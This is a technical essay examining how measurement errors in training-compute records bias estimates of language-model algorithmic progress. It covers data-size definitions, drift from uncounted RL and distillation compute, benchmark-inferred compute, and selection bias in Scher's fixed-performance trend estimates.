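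- **Dataset size** ignores repetition. They used it for their main estimate, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for computer vision.
- **Tokens seen** is the dataset size multiplied by the number of epochs. Hoffmann and colleagues used this definition in the Chinchilla study.
- **Tokens seen with diminishing returns** gives later epochs less weight.

The third definition draws on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), in which Muennighoff and colleagues ran a large set of controlled experiments and found that repeating data helps, but by less and less. Ho and colleagues conclude from this work that the benefit drops significantly after about four epochs.

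*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) writes out the idea as a sum. If a dataset has U tokens and each epoch is worth a fraction r less than the one before, E epochs are worth

effective tokens = U × [1 − (1 − r)^E] / r

With r = 0.1, four epochs are worth 3.4 times the dataset, while 100 and 1,000 epochs are both worth 10 times the dataset.

Ho and colleagues refitted their equation with each definition, either dropping the models with unknown epochs or assuming one epoch. These are the estimated doubling times in months, with 95% intervals, from the preprint and the conference version:

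| Definition of D | Models with unknown epochs | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Kept | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | Dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | Assumed one epoch | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns | Dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns | Assumed one epoch | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

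The median doubling times range from 3.5 to 9.2 months in the preprint and from 1.7 to 6.1 months in the conference version. A doubling time of 6.1 months is a yearly gain of about 4×, and one of 1.7 months is a yearly gain of about 130×. The preprint calls the results robust to the definition of D, but the conference version calls the estimates "highly noisy".

Part of the spread comes from changing the sample. Dropping the models with unknown epochs removes a large share of the data, so it's fairer to compare rows that use the same models. In the preprint, the three rows that keep every model are close, at 8.4, 9.1 and 9.2 months, and dropping models had a much larger effect than redefining D. In the conference version, the same three rows give 6.1, 1.7 and 5.8 months. The 1.7 comes from the row that uses tokens seen with one epoch assumed.

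Some papers in the sample report training for 100 to 1,000 epochs, which probably explains why this combination performs so poorly. Under the tokens-seen definition, such a model's D is 100 to 1,000 times its dataset size. That is a difference of 4.6 to 6.9 on the natural-log scale, or three to five years of growth in training compute. If a similar paper doesn't report its number of epochs, assuming one epoch makes its D hundreds of times too low. With diminishing returns, the possible error is much smaller, and in the example with r = 0.1 it cannot exceed a factor of 10.

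Among the models with known epochs, the conference version has a parameter exponent of 0.090 and a data exponent of 0.026 when D allows for diminishing returns. When D is tokens seen, the parameter exponent rises to 0.168 and the data exponent falls to 0.018. This is roughly what the two-input example predicts if tokens seen is a noisy measure of useful data and its errors shift weight onto N. But the 90% intervals for the parameter exponent overlap heavily (0.070 to 0.172 and 0.077 to 0.193), so the evidence is weak.

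Ho and colleagues chose dataset size for simplicity, and say that a definition with diminishing returns would also be feasible. However, 6ND gives the training compute only if D counts every pass over the data. For a model trained for 100 epochs, using dataset size makes the compute estimate 100 times too low. The "compute" in the headline doubling time is therefore parameters times unique tokens, which understates the operations performed when a model repeats its data.

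A cleaner approach would be to keep epochs as a third input, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) does when it describes a training run by its token, parameter and epoch counts. The effect of repetition on performance could then be estimated from the data, while compute would always be 6ND times the number of epochs. This approach would still require an epoch count for every model.

### What a negative doubling time means

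One doubling-time interval in the table runs from −7.3 to 20.2 months. A doubling time of −7.3 months means that algorithms become half as efficient every 7.3 months.

The interval has a negative lower bound because at least 2.5% of the resampled fits implied that algorithms were getting worse, so Ho and colleagues conclude that this version of the model shows no statistically significant improvement. As progress slows, the doubling time grows without limit, and it jumps to a large negative number when progress turns into decline. The interval therefore passes through infinity, which corresponds to no progress, rather than through zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress.

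It would be clearer to calculate the interval for the efficiency rate g, which passes smoothly through zero, and then convert it. The ends of these intervals are also imprecise because each interval comes from 100 resamples, so the lowest 2.5% consists of two or three fits.

Small samples can cause the same problem without any change to D. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis without transformers, which removed almost half of the models. The median was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

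### Why the split between parameters and data is unstable

The main fit of the 2024 equation assigns nearly all progress to data efficiency, but the sample can't really tell the two yearly rates, δ_N and δ_D, apart. If the parameter term makes up a share w of the predicted loss, better algorithms reduce the log of the loss each year by

w δ_N + (1 − w) δ_D

The regression can separate δ_N from δ_D only if w differs widely between models. With the preprint's fitted constants, w is about 0.54 for the smallest model and dataset on WikiText-103. The fitted exponents are so low that w changes little as models or datasets grow. Making a model 1,000 times larger without changing its data shrinks the parameter term by only 37%, which lowers w to about 0.42. For most models w is therefore close to one half, so raising δ_N fits the data almost as well as raising δ_D by the same amount.

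This explains the trade-off between the two rates in the resampled fits. Their sum is positive in 95.2% of 1,000 resamples in the preprint and 94.9% in the conference version. The sum varies less than either rate, but the efficiency rate is δ_N/β_N + δ_D/β_D. Because the fitted β_D is smaller than β_N, the same amount of progress raises the efficiency rate more if the regression assigns it to data than to parameters.

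The table below keeps the sum at 0.040 and the exponents at 0.068 and 0.040, as in the preprint's main fit. All values of δ_N and δ_D are within the preprint's 95% intervals.

| δ_N | δ_D | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency | Doubling time for compute efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.08 | Halves every 14 months | Doubles every 4 months | 5.9 months |
| 0.004 | 0.036 | Doubles every 12 years | Doubles every 9 months | 8.7 months |
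| 0.03 | 0.01 | Doubles every 19 months | Doubles every 33 months | 12.0 months |

The conclusions about parameters and data are completely different, while the overall doubling time changes by a factor of two. That twofold range still covers much of the preprint's 95% interval, so uncertainty about the split may account for a good part of the uncertainty in the headline rate.

Redefining D can push the fit towards one end of this trade-off. When D is defined as tokens seen, the preprint estimates a δ_N of −0.069 and a δ_D of 0.075. The regression probably couldn't separate parameter efficiency from data efficiency, since these estimates, taken literally, mean that parameter efficiency halved every 16 months while data efficiency doubled every 2.7 months.

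The same caution applies when Ho and colleagues attribute the improvement between pairs of models to four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. In the preprint, parameter efficiency accounts for at most 5% of the improvement. The conference version omits it from the table because its share is almost always zero. These shares come from the same fitted coefficients, so they aren't independent evidence that parameter efficiency didn't improve.

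### Tokens of different sizes

Even an exact token count can be misleading, because a token isn't a fixed amount of text. Older language models often treated each word as a token, while later ones split many words into pieces. If a tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word, D is 30% larger than it would be if the same text were counted in words. This error is small compared with the error from a missing epoch count. If every model used the same tokenizer, the choice of tokenizer would affect only a constant in the equation.

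The effect on measured performance is larger. If a model's loss averages 3.9 per word and its tokenizer produces 1.3 tokens per word, its loss per token is 3.0. The same predictions then have a perplexity of 20 per token instead of 49 per word. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which changing to word pieces lowered a recurrent network's perplexity by about 30%. This change could be mistaken for more than three years of algorithmic progress. They expect the change in tokenization to appear in their data as a one-time jump that may exaggerate the improvement from the first GPT model onwards.

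An added term in the equation tested whether tokenizers affected the result. The term depends on the log of the vocabulary size, the number of different tokens a model can use. Including it changed the median doubling time from 8.4 to 8.0 months in the preprint and from 6.1 to 5.5 months in the conference version. Predictions for held-out models were about as good as before.

The change is probably small partly because models tested on the same benchmark mostly have similar vocabulary sizes. Typical sizes are about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. The main equation has a separate constant for each benchmark, which already absorbs most of these differences. The check is reassuring about the performance scores in this sample, but it's a weak test for errors in D because it adjusts the loss, not the token counts.

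Tokens also differ in how much they help with a particular test. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, so training on Wikipedia is especially useful for it. Ho and colleagues mention an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text, without increasing the total amount of training data, lowered WikiText perplexity by 32%, from 8.27 to 5.59. Because N and D stayed the same, a change like this would count as algorithmic progress in a regression on historical models if it became more common over time.

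## Errors that change over time and compute that goes uncounted

Random errors average out to zero at every date, but other errors build up over time. If records of newer models leave out a larger share of training compute than records of older ones, compute appears to grow more slowly than it did. The regression then attributes the missing growth to better algorithms.

Let d be the yearly change in the average log error. Leaving random errors aside for the moment, recorded log compute is

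w = x + c + dt

where c is a constant. Replacing x with w − c − dt in the regression of performance on compute and date gives

y = (a − βc) + βw + (δ − βd)t + e

The scaling exponent β comes out right, but the date coefficient is now δ − βd. Dividing it by β gives the efficiency rate:

estimated g = g − d

Recorded compute grows at the true rate plus the drift:

estimated γ = γ + d

When undercounting gets worse, d is negative. Measured compute growth falls, and estimated algorithmic progress rises by the same amount, so the sum g + γ, the growth rate of effective compute, doesn't change.

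Suppose efficiency really improves 3× per year and compute grows 4.5× per year. If the undercount grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the regression gets the two rates exactly the wrong way round:

| Change in the average error | Estimated efficiency gain per year | Estimated compute growth per year | Effective compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercount grows 1.5× per year | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× |
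| No change | 3× | 4.5× | 13.5× |
| Overcount grows 1.5× per year | 2× | 6.75× | 13.5× |

A forecaster who takes both rates from the same dataset therefore gets the right growth in effective compute. But combining the inflated 4.5× efficiency gain with an accurate 4.5× compute growth rate from another source gives about 20× per year instead of 13.5×, because both rates include the growth in uncounted compute.

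The drift would not show up in the regression output, because the residuals are the same as they would be with perfect records. More data doesn't help. Taking β from a controlled experiment doesn't help either, because the bias comes in through the date.

Random errors add their own bias on top. With a reliability ratio of λ, the estimate becomes

estimated g = (g + γ)/λ − γ − d

In the earlier example, a λ of 0.73 turned a true rate of 3× per year into an estimate of 7.9×. Undercounting that grows by 1.5× per year would raise the estimate to about 12×.

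The average error can also jump instead of drifting steadily. If it jumps by a factor of m halfway through a sample of T years, and the models' dates are evenly spread, the jump has roughly the same effect as a steady drift of 1.5 × ln(m)/T per year. For example, if half the compute of every model in the second half of a four-year sample went uncounted, an efficiency trend of 3× per year would be estimated as 3.9× per year.

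Drift can also make progress look too slow. Ho and colleagues' main estimate for language models leaves out repeated passes over the training data. Developers of recent large models have mostly had enough text to avoid such passes. If, for illustration, the average undercount had fallen from 20× to nothing over the sample's 11 years, a true rate of 3.9× per year would appear as 3×.

### Fine-tuning in a separate column

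The main compute field in Epoch AI's database covers pre-training, including the pre-training of any model the developer built on. Fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if it clearly uses a pre-trained model in a distinct phase. Read literally, the second condition would also cover most reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

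Which compute gets counted probably depends on the estimation method. Applying the 6ND rule to the number of pre-training tokens leaves out all compute used after pre-training, while an estimate based on the number of chips and the length of the whole training period includes it. Two models with identical training could therefore have quite different recorded compute.

The later stages of training can be a large part of the compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives GPU-hours by stage for a model built on an existing base model. Of about 53,000 recorded hours, continued pre-training took 66%, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) took 32% and RL took 1.4%. An estimate that counted only the base model's compute would miss all of these hours. Even this total leaves out discarded runs and the compute spent on machine translation.

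### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI points out that people usually count only the student's compute and then measure a big efficiency gain. His example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

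The gain depends almost entirely on who pays for BERT:

| Rule | Compute charged, relative to BERT | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3% | 33× |
| Teacher's compute shared among ten students | 13% | 7.7× |
| All of the teacher's compute | 103% | None |

DistilBERT came out about a year after BERT, so the first rule implies progress of around 33× per year. The last rule implies a slight loss, because DistilBERT is a little worse than BERT.

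Running the teacher also takes compute. Generating D tokens with a teacher of N_T parameters takes about 2 × N_T × D operations, and training a student of N_S parameters on those tokens takes 6 × N_S × D. If the teacher is ten times as large as the student, generating the data takes 3.3 times as much compute as training on it. The ratio falls if the student is trained on the text several times and rises if the developer discards most of the teacher's output.

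None of this biases the efficiency rate unless the undercount changes over time. Suppose leaving out the teacher understates a distilled model's compute by a factor of m, and the share of distilled models in a sample rises by p per year. Then

d = −p × ln(m)

If m is 34, as it is for DistilBERT, and the share rises by ten percentage points per year, then d is −0.35, which turns 3× per year into 4.3×.

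There don't seem to be any yearly figures for this share, but the direction is fairly clear. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, says that modern development relies heavily on distillation and synthetic data. In one 2026 recipe, developers train several specialist teachers from a common starting point and then distil them into a single final model. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models made this way. A count that covers only the final student would omit the compute used to train the specialists.

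Whether distillation gives a lasting boost to measured progress is disputed. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of given quality. A commenter objected that the gain happens only once, because once all small models are distilled, they improve only as fast as the large models they learn from. Byrnes replied that better teachers allow more aggressive compression, so that a 40-billion-parameter student of a new model might match a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one.

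For training compute, which of them is right depends, under the drift formula, on how fast the teachers' compute grows relative to the students'. If both grow at the same rate, the undercount is a constant factor and doesn't affect the trend, as the commenter's argument would suggest. But if students stay the same size while their teachers' compute grows 4.5× per year, the undercount grows almost as fast, and nearly all the growth in the teachers' compute is mistaken for gains in the students' efficiency.

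Byrnes doubts that better data contributed much to the 2024 language-model estimate, because perplexity on a fixed text responds only slightly to training data quality. That may understate the effect of data, since adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text lowered WikiText perplexity by 32%. Still, distillation alone is unlikely to explain the fast rates. Ho notes that some studies in his survey tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

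### Whether to charge the student for its teacher

The argument for leaving out the teacher's compute is that someone has already used it. A lab that wants to match an existing model can learn from that model's outputs, and needs to count only the compute it must supply itself. For estimating how soon a modestly equipped lab can catch up, the relevant number is DistilBERT's 3%, plus the compute needed to run the teacher.

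However, the student couldn't exist without the teacher. Ho gives the example of a developer whose largest model has taken 10^25 FLOP to train. Distillation lets that developer reproduce the model's abilities with less compute, but it doesn't produce a better model from another 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary algorithmic progress would do both. He therefore says that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models, because a 33× gain from distillation isn't equivalent to having 33 times as much hardware.

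The right way to count compute depends on the question, and a rate estimated one way shouldn't be used for a question that requires the other. The most likely mistake is to estimate the rate from the student model's compute alone and then use it to forecast when the leading developers will reach a new level of capability, which would make the forecast too early.

Researchers must also choose whether to count the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. It thought that the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Leaving out experiments is reasonable when estimating efficiency, because the experiments are meant to find better algorithms. But the resulting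 rate of efficiency improvement is a poor guide to the total compute needed to develop a new frontier model.

In principle, a company that is catching up should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. Epoch AI checked this when two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending. Only MiniMax's share fitted the prediction, and final runs made up less than half of the total at both companies.

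### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

RL is the clearest example of uncounted compute that has grown over time. According to Epoch AI and its DeepMind co-authors, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU's AI Act was drafted. According to *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, RL used little compute at first, and developers scaled it up from late 2024. By December 2026, Lambert judged that, on balance, RL used more compute than pre-training.

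His main example is Beam, a model from the company Reflection. Reflection pre-trained it on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. RL therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip-time as pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Composer 1.5, from the coding company Cursor, also used more compute for RL than for pre-training its base model.

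Chip-time overstates RL's share of the operations, though, because much of RL is generating attempts at tasks, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, Beam's RL took about 0.85 times as many operations as its pre-training; the extremes give 0.24 to 2.3 times. Counting only pre-training would therefore understate Beam's compute by a factor of about 1.9, with a range of 1.2 to 3.3.

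Suppose that pre-training fell from 95% of total compute in 2023 to 50% in 2026, and that a dataset records only pre-training compute. The undercount would then grow by about 1.24× per year, and a true efficiency gain of 3× per year would appear as 3.7×. If all the change happened in the last two years and the sample covered only those years, the estimate would be 4.1×. These biases are moderate compared with the published ranges. The example also assumes that the whole industry resembles Beam, but RL took only 1.4% of the recorded GPU-hours for the Indic model.

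The bias can be much larger for a single developer. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. A record of pre-training compute would show the same figure for all these models, so γ would be zero. With no recorded compute growth, the estimate of 6× per year from Ho and colleagues' benchmark study would become 26×.

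Whether RL belongs in the compute figure also depends on how the study measures performance. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on RL, so a regression on loss should leave out RL compute. A regression on benchmark scores should include it.

Kaplan's data show how far loss and capability scores can diverge. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly equal loss, but 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives their scores as 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic didn't test all the models with the same settings, so small differences may not mean much, but different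 settings don't easily explain the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Undercounting compute makes efficiency progress look too fast, while inferring compute from benchmark scores tends to make it look too slow. Such inferences also build an assumption about efficiency into the data.

The method asks how much compute the reference models would have needed to get a given score. Suppose the reference models date from t₀, and the estimator corrects for later progress by assuming an efficiency rate of g₀. For a model from date t, the inferred log compute is

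w = x + (g − g₀)(t − t₀) + e/β

Here the error drifts by d = g − g₀ per year. Putting this into the drift formula gives

estimated g = g − (g − g₀) = g₀

So a regression on these figures returns whatever rate the estimator assumed. If the estimator made no correction, g₀ is zero and the regression finds no algorithmic progress, because the figures count all of the real progress as compute growth.

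When the reference models are older than the target model, they make its compute estimate too high and the estimated rate of efficiency progress too low. If true progress is 3× per year, reference models that are one year out of date make the compute estimate three times the true value. Reference models that are more efficient than the target have the opposite effect.

A real dataset mixes these entries with others, which dilutes the bias. Suppose the reference models are always a year out of date, and the share of inferred entries rises from zero to one half over three years. The average error then grows by 1.2× per year, and a true rate of 3× per year appears as 2.5×.

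Epoch AI's database records the estimation method, so users can filter these entries out, as Epoch AI advises. This removes the circularity, but most of the models it excludes are closed models from leading developers, for which there was no better estimate.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders have overestimated the training compute of recent models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't be considered a 10^26 FLOP model (Willison, 2025).

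McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, estimating Claude's compute by comparing its scores with those of other companies' models would give too high a figure, even if the reference models were up to date. Suppose outside figures were accurate in 2023 and three times too high by 2026. A true efficiency gain of 3× per year would appear as 2.1×, and this understatement would more than cancel the effect of leaving out RL. The net direction of drift in current datasets is therefore uncertain.

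### Secrecy and growing random errors

The random errors have probably changed in size over time too. Most models in the 2024 language-model sample had published parameter and token counts, but developers have rarely announced compute figures for the largest recent models.

AI companies generally keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing even an upper bound had a downside. Outside reviewers with special access face similar limits. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

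If random errors are classical and grow over time, so does the bias they cause. Suppose the true rate is 3× per year throughout, compute grows 4.5× per year, and the true spread around the trend is one order of magnitude. Suppose also that the older half of the models has errors of the Confident size and the newer half has errors of the Speculative size. A regression on the older half gives 3.7× per year, and one on the newer half gives 26×. Someone comparing the two would conclude that algorithmic progress had sped up enormously, even though only the quality of the records had changed.

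Pooling all the models gives an estimate of about 10× per year. The attenuation formula still holds for the whole sample if σ² is the average error variance, so the recent models' errors affect the result most.

The false acceleration would mostly disappear only if people filled in missing compute figures with typical values for the date, which produces Berkson errors. Researchers should therefore test any claim that efficiency progress has recently accelerated on models whose developers published their compute.

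## Errors in trends fitted at a fixed level of performance

Random error in compute doesn't bias a fixed-performance trend, the line through equally good models released at different dates. Compute is the outcome of that regression instead of an explanatory variable, so attenuation doesn't arise. The equation is

w = c − gt + u

where w is recorded log compute, c is a constant and u is the error. If u averages zero at every date, an error that makes the line too steep is as likely as one that makes it too shallow. But most of these lines run through only a few models, so a single estimate can be a long way off.

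### How wide the interval is

If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = σ / √[Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where tᵢ is each model's date and t̄ is the average date.

If four models are released at six-month intervals, the fitted line spans 18 months. Their release dates lie 0.25 or 0.75 years from the average date, and the squares of these four distances add up to 1.25. With errors of the Likely size (0.61 orders of magnitude), the standard error of the trend is 0.61/√1.25 = 0.55 orders of magnitude per year. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, a factor of about 12. A true efficiency gain of 3× per year could therefore be estimated at anywhere from 0.26× to 35×. The low end would mean that the compute needed for the same performance nearly quadrupled each year.

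The table gives the same interval for four evenly spaced models over shorter and longer periods:

| Time from first model to last | Confident errors | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.09× to 100× | 0.002× to 4,800× |
| 18 months | 0.93× to 9.7× | 0.26× to 35× |
| 3 years | 1.7× to 5.4× | 0.88× to 10× |

The length of the period matters more than the number of models. For n evenly spaced models over T years, the formula becomes

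standard error = (σ/T) × √[12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1))]

Doubling T, the time between the first and last models, halves the standard error of the fitted trend, while going from four evenly spaced models to eight reduces it by only a fifth. Adding a third model halfway between two others doesn't reduce it.

These intervals are too narrow for two reasons. First, they treat σ as known. Estimating it from the scatter of four points requires a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the 18-month interval for Likely errors then typically runs from about 0.01× to 670×. Second, they leave out real differences between developers. Two labs can need different amounts of compute to reach the same performance on the same day, and this scatter widens the interval just as recording errors do.

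The slope is also unbiased only if the errors in compute are unrelated to date among models of equal performance. Filling gaps with typical values can break this condition, though it does little harm when compute is an explanatory variable. Suppose efficiency improves 3× per year, so that a 2026 model matches a 2024 model with a ninth of the compute. Typical compute grows 4.5× per year, so it is about 20 times higher in 2026 than in 2024. Assigning the 2026 model the typical value for its year would make a large efficiency gain look like a large loss. Inferring compute from benchmark scores would give both models the same compute estimate, so the fitted trend would be flat.

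### GPT-5 and Grok 4

The line through Grok 4 and GPT-5 is an extreme example of a trend fitted over a short period. The models are one month apart, so converting their compute ratio to a yearly rate raises it, and any error in it, to the twelfth power. This gives the implied gain of 5^12 per year.

Suppose the two models really used the same compute and both records had errors of the Confident size. The error in the log of their ratio would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.29 = 0.41 orders of magnitude, which gives the recorded ratio a 90% interval of a factor of 4.7 either way. The records would differ by at least as much as the fivefold gap about 9% of the time, or about 42% of the time with Likely errors.

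The actual estimates are probably less accurate than the Confident grade implies. GPT-5's figure is a rough inference, and Epoch AI says its Grok 4 figure relies largely on public statements from xAI that "are often vague".

Even if the fivefold gap is real, it doesn't show a fivefold improvement in one month. Epoch AI notes that the models with the most training compute aren't necessarily the best performers. OpenAI may have had better methods than xAI for some time, in which case the trend line measures the difference between the two companies' methods.

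Ho and colleagues require at least three models to fit a line, so these two models can't form one on their own, but a minimum time span would be better protection. With Confident errors, two models must be about 20 months apart before the 95% interval for the yearly rate narrows to a factor of three either way.

The same errors matter much less over long periods. Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weights model that OpenAI released about five years later. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The survey uses this comparison to estimate an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× per year. A fivefold error in one of the compute figures would change that yearly rate by a factor of only 5^(1/5), or about 1.4.

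### The bias from keeping only the cheapest model

Random error biases the slope if the analyst keeps only the model with the lowest recorded compute at each date. A model can have the lowest figure because it took little compute to train or because its compute was under-recorded. The lowest of several noisy figures is therefore too low on average, and it gets lower as the number of figures increases.

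Suppose several models perform equally well and all used the same compute. If the errors are normal, the lowest record among three is on average 0.85σ below the truth, and the lowest among ten is 1.54σ below. In multiples of compute, the lowest record understates the truth by these factors:

| Number of candidates | Confident errors | Likely errors | Speculative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
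| 3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 25 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 18 | 72 |

A constant understatement wouldn't affect the slope, but later dates tend to have more candidates because the number of AI developers has grown. If the number of candidates rises from 3 to 10 in two years, the lowest record falls by an extra 0.69σ. This creates a spurious efficiency gain of about 1.3× per year with Confident errors and 1.6× with Likely errors, so a true gain of 3× per year would appear as 3.8× or 4.9×.

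Errors that grow over time have the same effect. If the number of candidates stayed at ten while errors grew from the Confident level to the Likely level over two years, the trend would show a spurious efficiency gain of about 1.8× per year.

The bias is smaller when the candidates' true compute varies, because some then use too much compute for an error to make them appear to use the least. If true compute has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the spurious gain with Likely errors falls from 1.6× to about 1.3× per year. The lowest true compute also tends to fall as the number of candidates grows. That part of the trend is real, although it may come from more attempts rather than better methods.

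A common version of the method keeps a model only if it used less compute than every earlier model at its level of performance. A line through these records can only slope downward, so the method can't detect efficiency that stayed flat or got worse. If ten equally good models were released one after another and all used the same compute, random error alone would make about three of them look like new records. With Likely errors, the lowest recorded compute would fall about 8.7-fold from the first model to the last, even though efficiency hadn't improved.

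### Scher's estimates

Scher's 2025 analysis for MIRI uses this version. He took compute figures from Epoch AI's database and performance scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks. He set performance levels every five points from 5 to 65. In the main analysis, 80 models reached the lowest level and two reached the highest. He fitted each line to two to eight models.

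He dealt with uncertain compute by using only Confident and Likely records in the main analysis, then repeating it with Confident records alone and with all records. These are the yearly efficiency gains, as multiples:

| Index level | Confident only | Confident and Likely | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 70 | 70 |
| 15 | 33 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 40 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 266 | 210 | 118 |
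| 30 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| 35 | 19 | 26 | 34 |
| 40 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 45 | 19,400 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 × 10^16 |
| 55 | 5.7 | 11 | 2.2 × 10^9 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 × 10^8 |
| 65 | No line | No line | 2.1 × 10^9 |
| **Median** | **13** | **16** | **70** |
| **Weighted mean** | **47** | **57** | **55** |

The enormous values in the last column come from trend lines that start on Grok 4's release date and end two or three months later. At level 50, adding less certain records changes the estimate from 2.1× to 27 quadrillion× per year. Scher gave levels 50 and above no weight in his mean, but they do affect the median.

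The trends at the lowest levels are also unstable because those for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start from the compute estimate for GPT-4, the first model in the main dataset to pass them. GPT-3.5 came out earlier and scored 8.3, enough to pass level 5, but it had no compute estimate. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, the grade that the main analysis was meant to exclude. When only Confident records are used, the trends start later, and the estimate for level 10 falls from 70× to 1.2× per year, while the estimate for level 20 rises from 8.6× to 40×.

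The 30,000× estimate comes from six models released within seven months. Grok 3, the first on the line, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level of performance about a week later with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI's list of large models. Scher points out that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week. The line fitted only to models with Confident compute estimates has three models in two months. If they were evenly spaced, errors in those estimates alone would give the slope a standard error of about 2.5 orders of magnitude per year.

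Removing this one level lowers the weighted mean from 57× to about 25× per year but barely changes the median, so the median is the more useful figure.

Scher found examples of the selection bias in his own data. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× per year because Epoch AI's compute figures for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, were wrong. He then checked the models with the most influence on the lines and corrected some of their figures. This should have reduced the bias, but it would miss any model whose overstated compute kept it off the lines, because no one would have a reason to check it.

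Errors in performance scores can cause the same kind of bias. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, strongly influences the line fitted at level 25, where the data also include Llama 3.1-405B. If EXAONE's score overstates its ability, the line is too steep even if the compute figures for both models are right.

### Objections and robustness checks

One critic argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving Scher's results, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× per year and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but thought the drop in the weighted mean was still large given that it was probably due to one model.

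Scher also removed the models on each line one at a time, each time recalculating which models had used the least training compute. Of the nine lines with at least three models, eight still gave about 8× per year or more whichever model he removed. The exception was level 10, where the estimate ranged from 1.2× to 10 million× per year. He concluded that outliers weren't the main reason for the fast rates.

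That conclusion seems right, but removing one model only shows what happens if one record is badly wrong. It doesn't test the effect of moderate errors in every record, and it doesn't remove the selection bias, because the model with the next-lowest recorded compute takes the removed model's place.

The critic's main remaining objection was that the estimates vary too much and depend on choices that shouldn't matter. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number, and that even the lower estimates were mostly above the 3× per year he had previously believed. Missing records could also make some lines too steep. For example, OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute, so with a good estimate for o1, the line wouldn't have started with Grok 3.

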